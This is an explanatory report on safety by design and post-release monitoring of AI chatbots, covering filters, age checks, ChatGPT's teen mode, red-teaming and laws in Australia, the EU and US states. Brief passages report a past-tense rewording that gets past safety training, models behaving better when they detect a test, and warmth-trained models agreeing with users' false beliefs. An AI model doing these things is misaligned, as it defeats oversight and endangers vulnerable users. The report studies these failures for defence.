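# Safety by design and real-time risk monitoring for deployed AI systems

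## What safety by design and monitoring mean for an AI product

Safety by design means finding the ways a product could hurt people, and removing or limiting them, while a company is still planning and building it. Monitoring means measuring or reviewing the product after release, either as people use it or later. Both practices are older than chatbots. Car makers design for crashes before they sell a car, and software firms have long monitored running services for faults. The "trust and safety" profession at online platforms relied at first on removing bad posts and has since moved towards preventing harm through platform design, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting hosted by Mozilla and Columbia University.

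A chatbot makes the problem harder because the product itself writes the content. Its language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text, composes a new reply to every message, so nobody can read the replies in advance.

The developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which puts it in a product, share the work. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT, while a firm that rents another company's model to build a homework helper is only a deployer. François and colleagues argue that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model, so a deployer that picks a well-behaved model still has most of its decisions to make.

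### The path of a message

Suppose a fifteen-year-old customer of such a homework firm types that she has been hurting herself and asks how to keep it from her parents.

The deployer uses a person's account to determine which rules apply to them. The crudest method is to ask for a birth date. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a more elaborate method for ChatGPT, in which a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age of the account, the hours of activity, patterns of use and the age the user gave. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage settings, which a misclassified adult can remove with a selfie check.

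The input filter comes next. It can automatically block or change a message before the model receives it. This step often involves a third party, such as the company hosting the model. Microsoft, which rents out OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, runs both the user's message and the model's answer through classifiers, programs that score text for particular kinds of harm. It supplies default settings, which customers can adjust separately for messages and answers. Under the rules in Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, customers need approval to turn the filters off, but not to loosen them until they stop only content rated "high" in severity. The same rules make customers responsible for keeping their applications within Microsoft's code of conduct.

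Blocking this message would probably be wrong, because a girl who has just disclosed self-harm would get an error notice. A deployer can instead have the filter flag the message for attention and pass it to a model that has instructions for such cases.

The model's behaviour comes from its training, which the developer controls, and its instructions, which the deployer mostly controls. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method, in which people rate a model's answers, the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers they rate well, and further training on known attacks teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The instructions are a standing text that the model receives with every conversation. The homework firm could use them to specify what the chatbot should do when a student mentions self-harm, but it can't retrain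 a rented model unless the developer offers that service.

The output filter checks the answer before the girl sees it. Control over this filter is divided in the same way as for the input filter. Some chatbots are also agents, which can take actions through tools such as a search engine or an email account. Microsoft offers two more checkpoints for agents, both still in preview. One checks the action the agent proposes, and the other checks what the tool returns.

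After each exchange, the product stores messages, answers and flags in a log. The deployer decides what its product records and for how long, which limits any later review. Hosts also review traffic. Microsoft, for example, looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a customer's service is breaking the code of conduct. This kind of review works well for catching a scammer who sends the same request four hundred times, but poorly for finding one distressed student, whose age and history the host doesn't know unless the deployer passes them on.

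All of this assumes that the homework firm rents its model. If it instead downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can copy, it has to do nearly every step itself. Most closed models that developers serve over the internet come with some filtering built in, as François and colleagues point out, but deployers of open models have to find and fit their own. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies, can't make anyone install a fix, and has a harder time observing how people use them.

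### Prevention, detection and response

The steps along this path serve three purposes. Prevention makes harmful exchanges less likely. Detection identifies those that still happen, or a person who is in danger. Response is what the company then does about it. One component can serve more than one purpose. For example, a filter that blocks an answer detects a problem and responds to it within a fraction of a second.

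ChatGPT is a good example for distinguishing the three, because one company controls every step and has published its intentions. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched a version for users aged 13 to 17. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it promised default protections on self-harm and safety notices to parents "in limited high-risk situations". In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, published its test of this version, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. According to the assessment, the teenage version is a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for certain accounts, rather than a separate model.

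For prevention, OpenAI had said that it would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with under-18s, even in creative writing, and it has added local helplines. The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm in the October test. But refusing to give instructions does little for a girl who is already hurting herself, and the chatbot failed to point testers to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that the Youth AI Safety Institute thought warranted it. The teenage protections also depend on the age check. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version over many days, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

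A filter's detection rate is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. If the filter is used to alert parents, "harmful" has to include messages that reveal danger to the writer. A novelist's question about a suicidal character can produce a false positive. Making a given filter more sensitive so that it catches more harmful items usually makes it flag more harmless ones too. OpenAI runs its classifiers on text, images and audio in real time and combines them with human review, which it needs because a flag protects people only if someone acts on it.

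OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* (Jackson, 2025) describes how software flags a conversation and trained staff read it. If they find signs of acute distress, they may notify the parents by email, text or push notification. OpenAI has also said that it will try to contact the authorities if it can't reach the parents and harm is imminent. This process depends on the software flagging the right conversations, and on a parent having linked an account and not opted out. Parents can't check for missed warning signs themselves, because the controls don't let them read the chats, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) explains.

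In the October test, 450 prompts triggered just two parent alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, and none of these conversations triggered an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that the system gives more weight to an account's history than to the severity of a teenager's latest message. The article adds that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process.

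Two alerts from 450 prompts would be a detection rate only if every prompt warranted an alert, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The lack of alerts from the new accounts is harder to justify. A company may have good reasons to wait for a pattern before it writes to a parent, because a false alarm can damage a teenager's trust or expose something private. Still, it is hard to see what would count as a "high-risk situation" if an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts does not.

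### What NIST counts as monitoring

People in the field use "monitoring" for anything from a server alarm to a study of teenagers' wellbeing. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to clarify the term in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. The paper defines the post-deployment period as starting once a system is in "at least partial working operation", so a trial with two hundred students counts. It defines monitoring as "any type of measurement" in that period, continuous or not, of the system and the components that interact with it directly. This excludes studies of how fast AI is spreading or how it affects the economy.

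NIST's definition of monitoring covers only measurement. It doesn't include responses such as writing to a parent or suspending an account, so a company could fully meet the definition without doing either.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with a question. The examples in the last column are illustrations for the homework chatbot.

| Category | NIST's question | What it might involve |
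|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Re-running last month's self-harm test messages to see whether the filter still flags them |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Checking that the filter stays up during the evening rush |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Studying how students in distress react to the chatbot's answers |
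| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Looking for users who reword a blocked request until it gets through |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Confirming that the firm keeps the records a law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Asking whether students who use the product end up better or worse off |

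Protecting users from harm is mainly a matter of human factors and security, followed closely by functionality, because filters can fail unnoticed. The discussion below focuses mainly on these three. Compliance matters where a law sets duties, and large-scale impacts matter for judging whether these measures reduce the number of people hurt. Operational monitoring is mostly ordinary engineering.

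The research doesn't quite match these priorities. Human factors made up a larger share of workshop participants' comments than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Among many other difficulties, Rao and colleagues suggest that human-factors monitoring may be underexplored. That category is the most informative one for a company worried about the fifteen-year-old.

### Why tests before release are not enough

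Most serious companies test a model before they release it, as they should, to find failures before users do. But a model can give different answers to the same message, so a test that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose a chatbot answers a message about self-harm dangerously once in a thousand times. A tester who sends the message a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answer. If users then send a million such messages, about a thousand of them will get a dangerous answer. A million is a plausible number for a product like ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users.

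Users also behave differently from testers. They write in languages the testers didn't try, and they reword things. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. They also describe a study in which models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. These models still scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable ones. A company choosing by test scores would have had no reason to avoid them, and warmth is attractive in a chatbot for teenagers. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use, so they may behave better when tested.

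Changes in users, inputs or the model can make a system perform differently from when its makers tested it. This is called drift. A deployer that rents its model may not control when this happens. When the developer updates the model, the instructions and filters that the homework firm tuned in spring are applied to a different model. Deliberate improvements can also cause drift. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran its full set of teenage-risk tests on ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of account after the teenage version launched. Some protections held up, but others were worse under the mode that OpenAI had introduced to strengthen them. The institute could tell only because it had the earlier results for comparison.

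## Finding the risks and designing them out before release

Because tests miss rare failures, some of a company's most valuable safety decisions come before there is anything to test. Machine designers have long worked on this assumption. ISO (2003), the international standards body, calls inherently safe design the "first and most important step" in reducing a machine's risks. A press that is too weak to crush a hand stays safe, whereas a guard can fail or be removed, and workers may not read the manual. The three-step method that IDEC, a manufacturer of safety equipment, explains to its customers therefore starts with removing the hazard or making it less dangerous, then adds guards, and relies on warnings last. ISO (2010) puts a risk assessment before these steps, because designers have to identify a hazard before they can remove it.

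Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, brought the idea to digital platforms with its Safety by Design initiative, begun in 2018 (eSafety Commissioner, 2019). Its *Safety by Design foundations* sets out three principles: the burden of safety should never fall solely on the user, products should respect users' dignity and autonomy, and companies should be transparent and accountable. The Victorian Government's summary of the first principle includes active steps to "engineer out potential misuse", which is close to the machine designer's rule. Australia has since adopted binding codes that cover companion chatbots, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million, according to SickKids' *AI Chatbots and Companions*.

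Nobody can list everything a chatbot might write, whereas a factory press can injure someone in only a limited number of ways. Howell (2026), in *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World?*, asks whether companies can anticipate harms in this way at all. The doubt is fair if companies promise complete safety, but it is weaker for predictable harms, such as a teenager lying about her age to get into an app for adults.

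### The 2024 principles for generative AI

In April 2024, two non-profits, All Tech Is Human and Thorn, an American group that fights child sexual abuse, published principles that adapt safety by design to generative AI. Ten companies committed to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the image-generation firm Invoke joined in July (Thorn, 2024). Some of the signatories helped write the paper behind the principles. The commitments cover only child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and other sexual harm to children, so a company could meet all of them and still release a companion chatbot that encourages suicide.

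The principles cover three stages of a model's life. During development, companies commit to removing abuse material from the training data. They also have to address the risk that a model trained on both adult pornography and innocent pictures of children may be able to combine the two. They commit to testing throughout development whether the model can produce abuse material, and to labeling its images and videos as AI-made with a mark that survives attempts to remove it. Investigators need that mark because convincing fakes take time away from their search for real children in danger.

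Companies commit to evaluating models for child safety before deploying them, catching abusive requests and outputs, and giving users a way to report problems. Companies that host other people's models should exclude those that generate abuse material. Developers should also document what they have done about child safety to inform firms that build on their models.

To maintain safety after release, companies commit to removing abusive tools, such as "nudify" apps that produce fake nude pictures, from their platforms and search results. They also promise to fund research that keeps their safeguards up to date, and to find and remove abuse material on their services.

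### Listing users and ranking harms

The principles set out what a company should achieve, but most of the work is deciding which risks matter for a particular product. Suppose a small company rents a model from a developer and wants to release a companion chatbot, built for ongoing emotional or social conversation. Users pick a character, which remembers them and is available at any hour, and anyone with a phone can sign up.

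The company should start by listing the people who will use the product, including those it would rather not have as users. Even if it designs the app for lonely adults, some teenagers and children will install it, as will people in a mental health crisis and people who have just lost a partner. Hayes, in a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, reports that a third of American teenagers would rather confide in an AI companion than in a human, and that two thirds of British children use chatbots for emotional advice.

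The next step is to consider foreseeable misuse. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* recommends that developers test for "foreseeable unintended use cases" as well as intended ones, which is also good practice for deployers. A user might ask a character to play a child in a sexual scene. A controlling husband might read his wife's conversations, and the eSafety Commissioner has written separate guidance on this kind of misuse. The company will think of more cases if it asks people who know its likely users. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) notes that parents and child-development experts are largely excluded from decisions about how companions work.

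The company can then rank the harms by severity and likelihood. The entries below are illustrative.

| Harm | Severity | Likelihood | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character encourages a suicidal user | Possible death | Low per conversation, high across all users | Solve before release |
| A child reaches sexual role-play | Severe | High if the only check is a birth date | Remove the feature or check age properly |
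| A user gives up friends for the companion | Moderate to severe, and slow | Unknown | Limit the features that feed it, and study users after release |
| Someone else reads intimate conversations | Severe for some users | Moderate | Store less and lock the app |
| A character gets the plot of a film wrong | Trivial | High | Accept |

Likelihood is harder to estimate than severity, because companies can misjudge how people will behave. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's progress report on the signatories, records that Invoke detected 3,302 prompts attempting to make abuse material, and had not expected so many on a commercial product. When a company has no good estimate of likelihood, it should rank risks by severity.

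### Choosing measures for the companion

A company can act on the training data, the model's behaviour, the product's features and its default settings. This one rents its model, so it can only question the developer about training data. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) warns that a general filter for adult content may miss CSAM, so the company should ask about CSAM specifically. It can shape the model's behaviour through its instructions. It shouldn't pick a model for warmth alone, because there is evidence that extra training for warmth can make models less reliable.

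The developer has full control over features and defaults, which account for much of the danger. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, traces the risk of harm to the combination of memory, emotional mirroring, human-like design and constant availability. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends that lawmakers target design features rather than content. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) treats human likeness as something designers can reduce to lower the risk for adolescents. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further and require a "non-personified" default for everyone under 18. For AI companions, that comes close to abolishing the product for teenagers, which may be the right answer.

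Memory makes a companion feel like a companion. The company could keep nothing between conversations, keep only what users can see and delete, or remember everything by default. Keeping nothing protects privacy and probably weakens attachment, but it also prevents the company from detecting that a user has sounded worse every night for a month. Keeping only what users can see and delete looks best, perhaps with a separate, restricted record of signs of danger. Parents could also have a switch for memory, which OpenAI planned for ChatGPT, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. The memory design would have failed if characters brought up details that users had deleted, or mentioned an old suicidal remark as though it were a shared secret.

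Romantic role-play offers the clearest chance to remove a hazard. If developers block it for every character, children can't reach it even when the age check fails. But many adults want it, and respecting their autonomy is also part of safety by design. The alternatives are to limit it to users who have proved they are adults, or to allow romance but nothing explicit. The British government plans to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play, and to restrict "intimate functionalities" on other chat apps, according to CMS (2026), a law firm. Removing romance would still leave a lot of emotional reliance. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* argues that teenagers overwhelmingly choose ChatGPT as their AI companion, and that they use it as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. Signs of failure would include test accounts for minors reaching a sexual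 scene by calling it a story, or characters refusing a request one day and agreeing to it a few days later.

Companies can have a commercial interest in long sessions even when shorter ones would be safer. The campaign group Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) puts average daily use of Character.AI, a popular companion app, as high as 93 minutes, 18 more than TikTok. The company could suggest breaks, let parents set limits, or stop conversations after a fixed time. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the technology think tank ITIF prefers parental controls to bans. It praises an American bill for letting parents set time limits and turn off rewards and push notifications. Parents can adjust these limits to suit their family, but the limits don't protect a child whose parents don't know about the app. A fixed limit protects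 that child, but it could cut off someone who is describing a plan to kill himself, so it needs an exception for crises. The easiest measure is to drop the notifications in which a character says it misses the user. Warning signs include long sessions at three in the morning, users who open a second account when the first reaches its limit, and a product team that treats both as successes.

Age assurance means any method of estimating or checking a user's age. Asking for a birth date is free and requires no sensitive documents, but a child can enter a false one in seconds. Estimating age from behaviour spares most adults an identity check, but it needs data that a new app doesn't have and will misjudge some people. A selfie or an identity document gives stronger evidence, but it reduces privacy and makes some adults give up. OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* calls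 for "privacy-preserving age assurance" and proportionate safeguards. The sensible course for this company is to give everyone the protections suitable for a teenager and ask for proof of age only when someone wants an adult feature. An error then usually inconveniences an adult instead of leaving a child unprotected. The company should also look for accounts registered to adults that keep mentioning homework, because the check has failed if nothing changes for them. The Youth AI Safety Institute found a similar failure when a tester told ChatGPT she was 13.

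For crisis replies, the company could show a fixed message with a helpline, let the model write a supportive answer around that helpline, or bring in a person. A fixed message is predictable and easy to test, but it can feel dismissive. A model can respond to what the user said, but it can also get it wrong. CHILD USA, a child-protection think tank, wants lawmakers to require rapid escalation to a human, among other duties, which would take trained staff at every hour. A small company that can't provide them shouldn't imply that it does. It could combine a fixed helpline with a tested, model-written reply, and have the character drop its role at once. Otherwise a "boyfriend" may answer a suicidal message in character, one of the product's worst possible failures. Lesser failures include showing helplines for the wrong country and having the character resume flirting two messages later.

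### Red-teaming, release and the power to stop

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Single prompts are a poor test of an AI companion because its distinctive dangers come from memory and long relationships. The red team should keep some accounts going for weeks, posing as a lonely adult, a teenager with a false birth date, and someone whose mood slowly worsens. It should also test features in combination, for example by mentioning suicide during a romantic scene.

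The law limits some pre-release testing. Meta told Thorn that US federal law forbids creating CSAM, even to test a safety system. Our company therefore needs legal advice before it tests for CSAM risks, and may have to rely on evidence from the developer.

A team should write its release conditions before it sees the test results, because a team that has already announced a launch date will find most results acceptable. One condition might be that no account registered to a minor reaches a sexual scene in 3,000 varied attempts. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, the chance of seeing no failures would be only about 5% (0.999 to the power of 3,000). A clean run is therefore decent evidence that the rate is lower, but only for attempts like the ones the team made.

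Releasing in stages adds another check. Mistral, the French developer, told Thorn that it typically starts with 5% of users and expands if its measurements look normal. Anthropic described releasing first to employees, then to selected customers, and then to everyone. These stages catch common failures much better than rare ones. If the company expects a million users for the companion and a serious failure affects one in 100,000 each week, a one-week release to 5% of them would produce half an incident on average, and the company would have about a 60% chance of seeing none.

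Somebody must also have the power to stop the launch. Partnership on AI advises companies to set up processes that define when a model should not be released, but such a process does little good if the head of sales can overrule it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. The companion company should name one person and a deputy to hold this power, and neither one's pay should depend on the launch date. If the chief executive can overrule them, she should have to give her reasons in writing.

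After release, the company should use incidents to improve the design. For each serious one, it should reproduce the failure, add it to the tests, and correct the ranking of harms if it was wrong. It should then choose a fix in the machine designer's order, trying to remove the hazard before adding safeguards. If characters resume flirting after a suicidal message, a better filter might catch more of those replies, but ending the romantic scene for good removes the problem.

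### What the signatories have done

Portnoff and Simpson give the fullest account of whether companies do any of this, though only for sexual harm to children. Their report covers April 2024 to April 2025. The companies themselves reported all the actions and figures in the table's middle column, and Thorn did not audit them. Thorn identified the gaps by comparing those statements with the commitments.

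| Commitment | What companies reported | Gaps that Thorn listed |
|---|---|---|
| Develop: clean the training data | Google found CSAM in training datasets in 2025, before training, and reported it. Anthropic was still setting up a check against lists of known abuse images. | None |
| Develop: stress-test models | Anthropic tested all its models. Google evaluated more than 700,000 responses in 2024. | Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, had run only two trial exercises |
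| Develop: mark AI-made content | Civitai, which hosts image models, and Invoke attach identifying data to every image | Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral had not checked that their marks withstand deliberate removal |
| Deploy: guard against abuse | Civitai detected 338,292 abusive prompts. Anthropic found and reported 859 uploads of CSAM. | Invoke had no detection for abusive images going in or coming out. Mistral had none for abusive outputs. |
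| Deploy: host models responsibly | Civitai removed 282 models that could produce abusive material | Civitai did not assess new models before hosting them |
| Deploy: inform other developers | Anthropic added a child-safety section to its model documentation | Civitai and Mistral had not |
| Maintain: keep out harmful tools | Google removed over a million web addresses from Search in 2024 because of CSAM | Civitai had no consistent process for finding nudify tools |
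| Maintain: invest in research | Civitai spent about a quarter of its development time on moderation tools. Invoke spent $244,000. | None |
| Maintain: fight abuse on platforms | Google reported more than five million pieces of content in 2024 to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | Civitai did not check images against outside lists of known CSAM. Mistral had no safeguards against customers retraining its models for abuse. |

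Gaps were found only at four of the smaller companies because only those four agreed to the comparison. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI just supplied links to reports they had already published. The lack of reported gaps for OpenAI or Google therefore doesn't mean they kept every commitment. Civitai looks worst in the table partly because it disclosed the most.

The figures also need careful reading. Mistral reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets, but Thorn notes that this refers to filtering for adult content in general, which can miss CSAM. Civitai put the accuracy of its output detectors at 75% to 80%, so they are wrong at least a fifth of the time. Large numbers of blocked prompts show that people try to misuse these tools and that the filters stop some attempts, but they don't show how many got through.

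Thorn nevertheless concludes in its summary of the year that safety by design "is effective" when companies implement it with rigour. The evidence supports a more modest conclusion, that some companies took concrete steps they might not otherwise have taken and several found abuse they would otherwise have missed. Thorn also has an interest in the conclusion, since it supplies detection software to companies including OpenAI. To its credit, it publishes the gaps and says that it did not verify the data.

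### Commitments kept and weakened

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine developers on 37 indicators for its Summer 2026 index. They used public evidence and a company survey up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth with a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

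The companies kept some of their promises. Anthropic continued to publish its models' intended behaviour and standing instructions, and OpenAI regularly reported on malicious users it had stopped. Five of the nine companies, including Meta and xAI, have published and updated frameworks for managing severe risks.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped the most important promise in those frameworks, which was some form of commitment to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger line. Anthropic now pledges only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements in response to rivals. One argument for these changes is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But a release condition offers little protection if it lapses when a competitor ignores it, and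 one of the reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

The grades deserve some caution because the institute can't verify what companies say about themselves, and its reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute also concedes that its measure of current harm relies largely on standard tests, which capture little of the self-harm and psychosis that people associate with chatbots. A buyer choosing a model for a companion chatbot can learn something from the index about how well a developer keeps its commitments, but very little about how the model will respond to a lonely user.

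### Who decides what counts as safe

In every step so far, the company has written its own list of harms and set its own pass mark. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, argues that this gives companies too much power. It analyses 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, examining both what the companies promise and how they use the language of safety.

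De and colleagues found that the companies describe safety as a responsibility shared with users, governments and civil society, but don't make clear who is accountable for actual harm. The documents present safety as a process that never ends. That is reasonable enough, but it also gives the companies an excuse for every failure. The companies invite collaboration but want light regulation. Anthropic, for example, asked for rules to be as "surgical" as possible. De and colleagues conclude that the companies let outsiders take part but keep the power to set priorities.

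A defender of the companies could answer that somebody has to write the first list, and that developers know their systems best. Nobody can foresee every use of a chatbot, so no company could honestly promise that its safety work was finished. Published definitions also help outsiders hold companies to their commitments. The Future of Life Institute relied partly on comparisons between new and old frameworks to show which pledges had weakened. De and colleagues acknowledge that their method is interpretive and that they studied only three companies' public statements, not their internal practices.

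This reply counters the suggestion that corporate safety talk is empty, but it doesn't deal with the harms that a company leaves off its list. A reviewer for the index similarly complained that developers' risk assessments used an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and did not discuss how the companies chose their risks. The companion company could pass every test it had set for suicide and sexual content while its users gradually stopped seeing their friends, because it never made preventing that kind of loneliness a condition of release. The company could reduce the problem by publishing its ranking and its pass marks before launch, and by letting people with no stake in the product add to both.

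## What the law requires and what outside advisers sell

Companies no longer decide entirely for themselves which harms to address. Lawmakers in Australia, Europe and several American states have begun to tell them which dangers to design against, what to watch for and when to report it. These were the main duties in early December 2026.

| Law | Who must comply | What they must do | From when | Maximum penalty |
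|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Age-Restricted Material Codes | Companion chatbots and other generative AI, social media, app stores, search engines and others | Assess the risk to children. High-risk services must check ages before giving access to pornography, extreme violence or self-harm material. | March 9, 2026 for chatbots | A$49.5 million for each breach of a direction to comply |
| Australia: Digital Duty of Care Act | Online services, including chatbots, but not low-risk small businesses | Reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm | Probably late 2027. Powers against "nudify" apps already apply. | 5% of global revenue |
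| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring and grading, or for safety functions in products | Monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system | €15 million or 3% of global turnover |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the most powerful models | Evaluate models, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how. | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of global turnover |
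| California: SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots of any size | Follow and publish a protocol for suicidal users, protect known minors, and report crisis referrals | January 1, 2026. Annual reports start on July 1, 2027. | Users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California: SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
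| New York: RAISE Act, and Illinois: SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety frameworks and report incidents, in New York within 72 hours. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. | January 1, 2027. Audits start in 2028. | In New York, $1 million for a first violation |

### Which laws reach a chatbot company

The last two rows don't apply to a small company that rents a model for its companion chatbot. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot falls outside that definition, even if the chatbot contributed heavily. New York has opened registration under its similar law, according to The Paypers'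 *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers.

Europe's rules for developers address harm to ordinary users more directly. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks signatories to report a death linked to their model within 10 days, and serious harm to physical or mental health within 15. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still meet their duties under the EU AI Act in some other way.

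The EU's duties for high-risk systems could apply to the homework firm if its chatbot began to grade students, because the Act treats AI that evaluates learning as high-risk. The firm would then need a plan for monitoring the product after release. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay for grading systems is sixteen months. Most companion chatbots aren't on the high-risk list.

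Of the American laws in the table, California's SB 243 fits the companion company best. It requires a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, including a notice that refers users at risk to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against showing them sexually explicit images, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. The law's weak point is that a company that never checks ages can claim not to know which users are minors.

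The annual report under SB 243 has a similar weakness. The operator has to state how many notices it issued referring users to crisis services. A low number could mean that few users were in danger or that the chatbot missed most of those who were. Regulators would need a sample of conversations to tell which.

Australia is stricter about age. The eSafety Commissioner's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) states that self-declaration of age "doesn't work", and cites research finding that 80% of Australian children aged 8 to 12 used social media, even though the minimum age was mostly 13. The codes accept photo identification, facial age estimation, credit card checks, digital identity wallets, confirmation by a parent and age estimates by AI. A company has to consider how accurate and fair its method is, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate.

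A company that adds a chatbot to its service must first assess the risk that children will use it to generate restricted material. If the risk is high, the company must check users' ages. If the risk is lower, it can instead use systems that stop the chatbot from producing the material. The age check can come at login or, as the eSafety Commissioner's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* explains, only when someone tries to reach the restricted material. The companion company could therefore keep its plan to ask for proof of age only when someone wants an adult feature.

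The fine of A$49.5 million applies to a company that breaches a direction to comply with a code. A company that fails to meet the code would normally receive a direction before it faced the fine, so a careless company could put off complying until it receives one.

Industry associations drafted these codes. One of the associations, the Digital Industry Group, represents Google, Meta and Microsoft. The eSafety Commissioner told the associations in April 2025 that their drafts fell short, and later objected that the rules for companion chatbots didn't extend to similar features inside messaging and social media services. The final codes cover those features. This is some evidence that an industry will commit to more when a regulator can reject its drafts than when it adopts voluntary principles.

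### Australia's new duty of care

The codes may not last long. On November 25, 2026, Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which sets minimum safety standards for online services, including AI chatbots. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, got the maximum penalty raised from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue.

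The Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a draft from September, would have started the duty twelve months after the bill became law and repealed the industry codes at the same time. If the final Act keeps that timetable, the duty will begin around the end of 2027. Under parts of the Act that already apply, the regulator can order the removal or blocking of apps and websites that mainly produce fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

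Under the duty, the legal question becomes whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent harm, instead of whether a child reached a forbidden kind of material. The government's plan in the Department of Infrastructure's *Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) included regular risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, and public reporting on whether those measures work. Most of the laws in the table require companies to describe their safeguards, but very few require evidence that the safeguards made anyone safer.

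It may also cover emotional reliance, which the companion company could easily leave off its list. An amendment from the independent MP Kate Chaney extended the bill's definition of harm to chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them instead of people. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that children could still use chatbots. The lower house passed the amendment with government support, but a company should check the wording of the final Act before redesigning anything.

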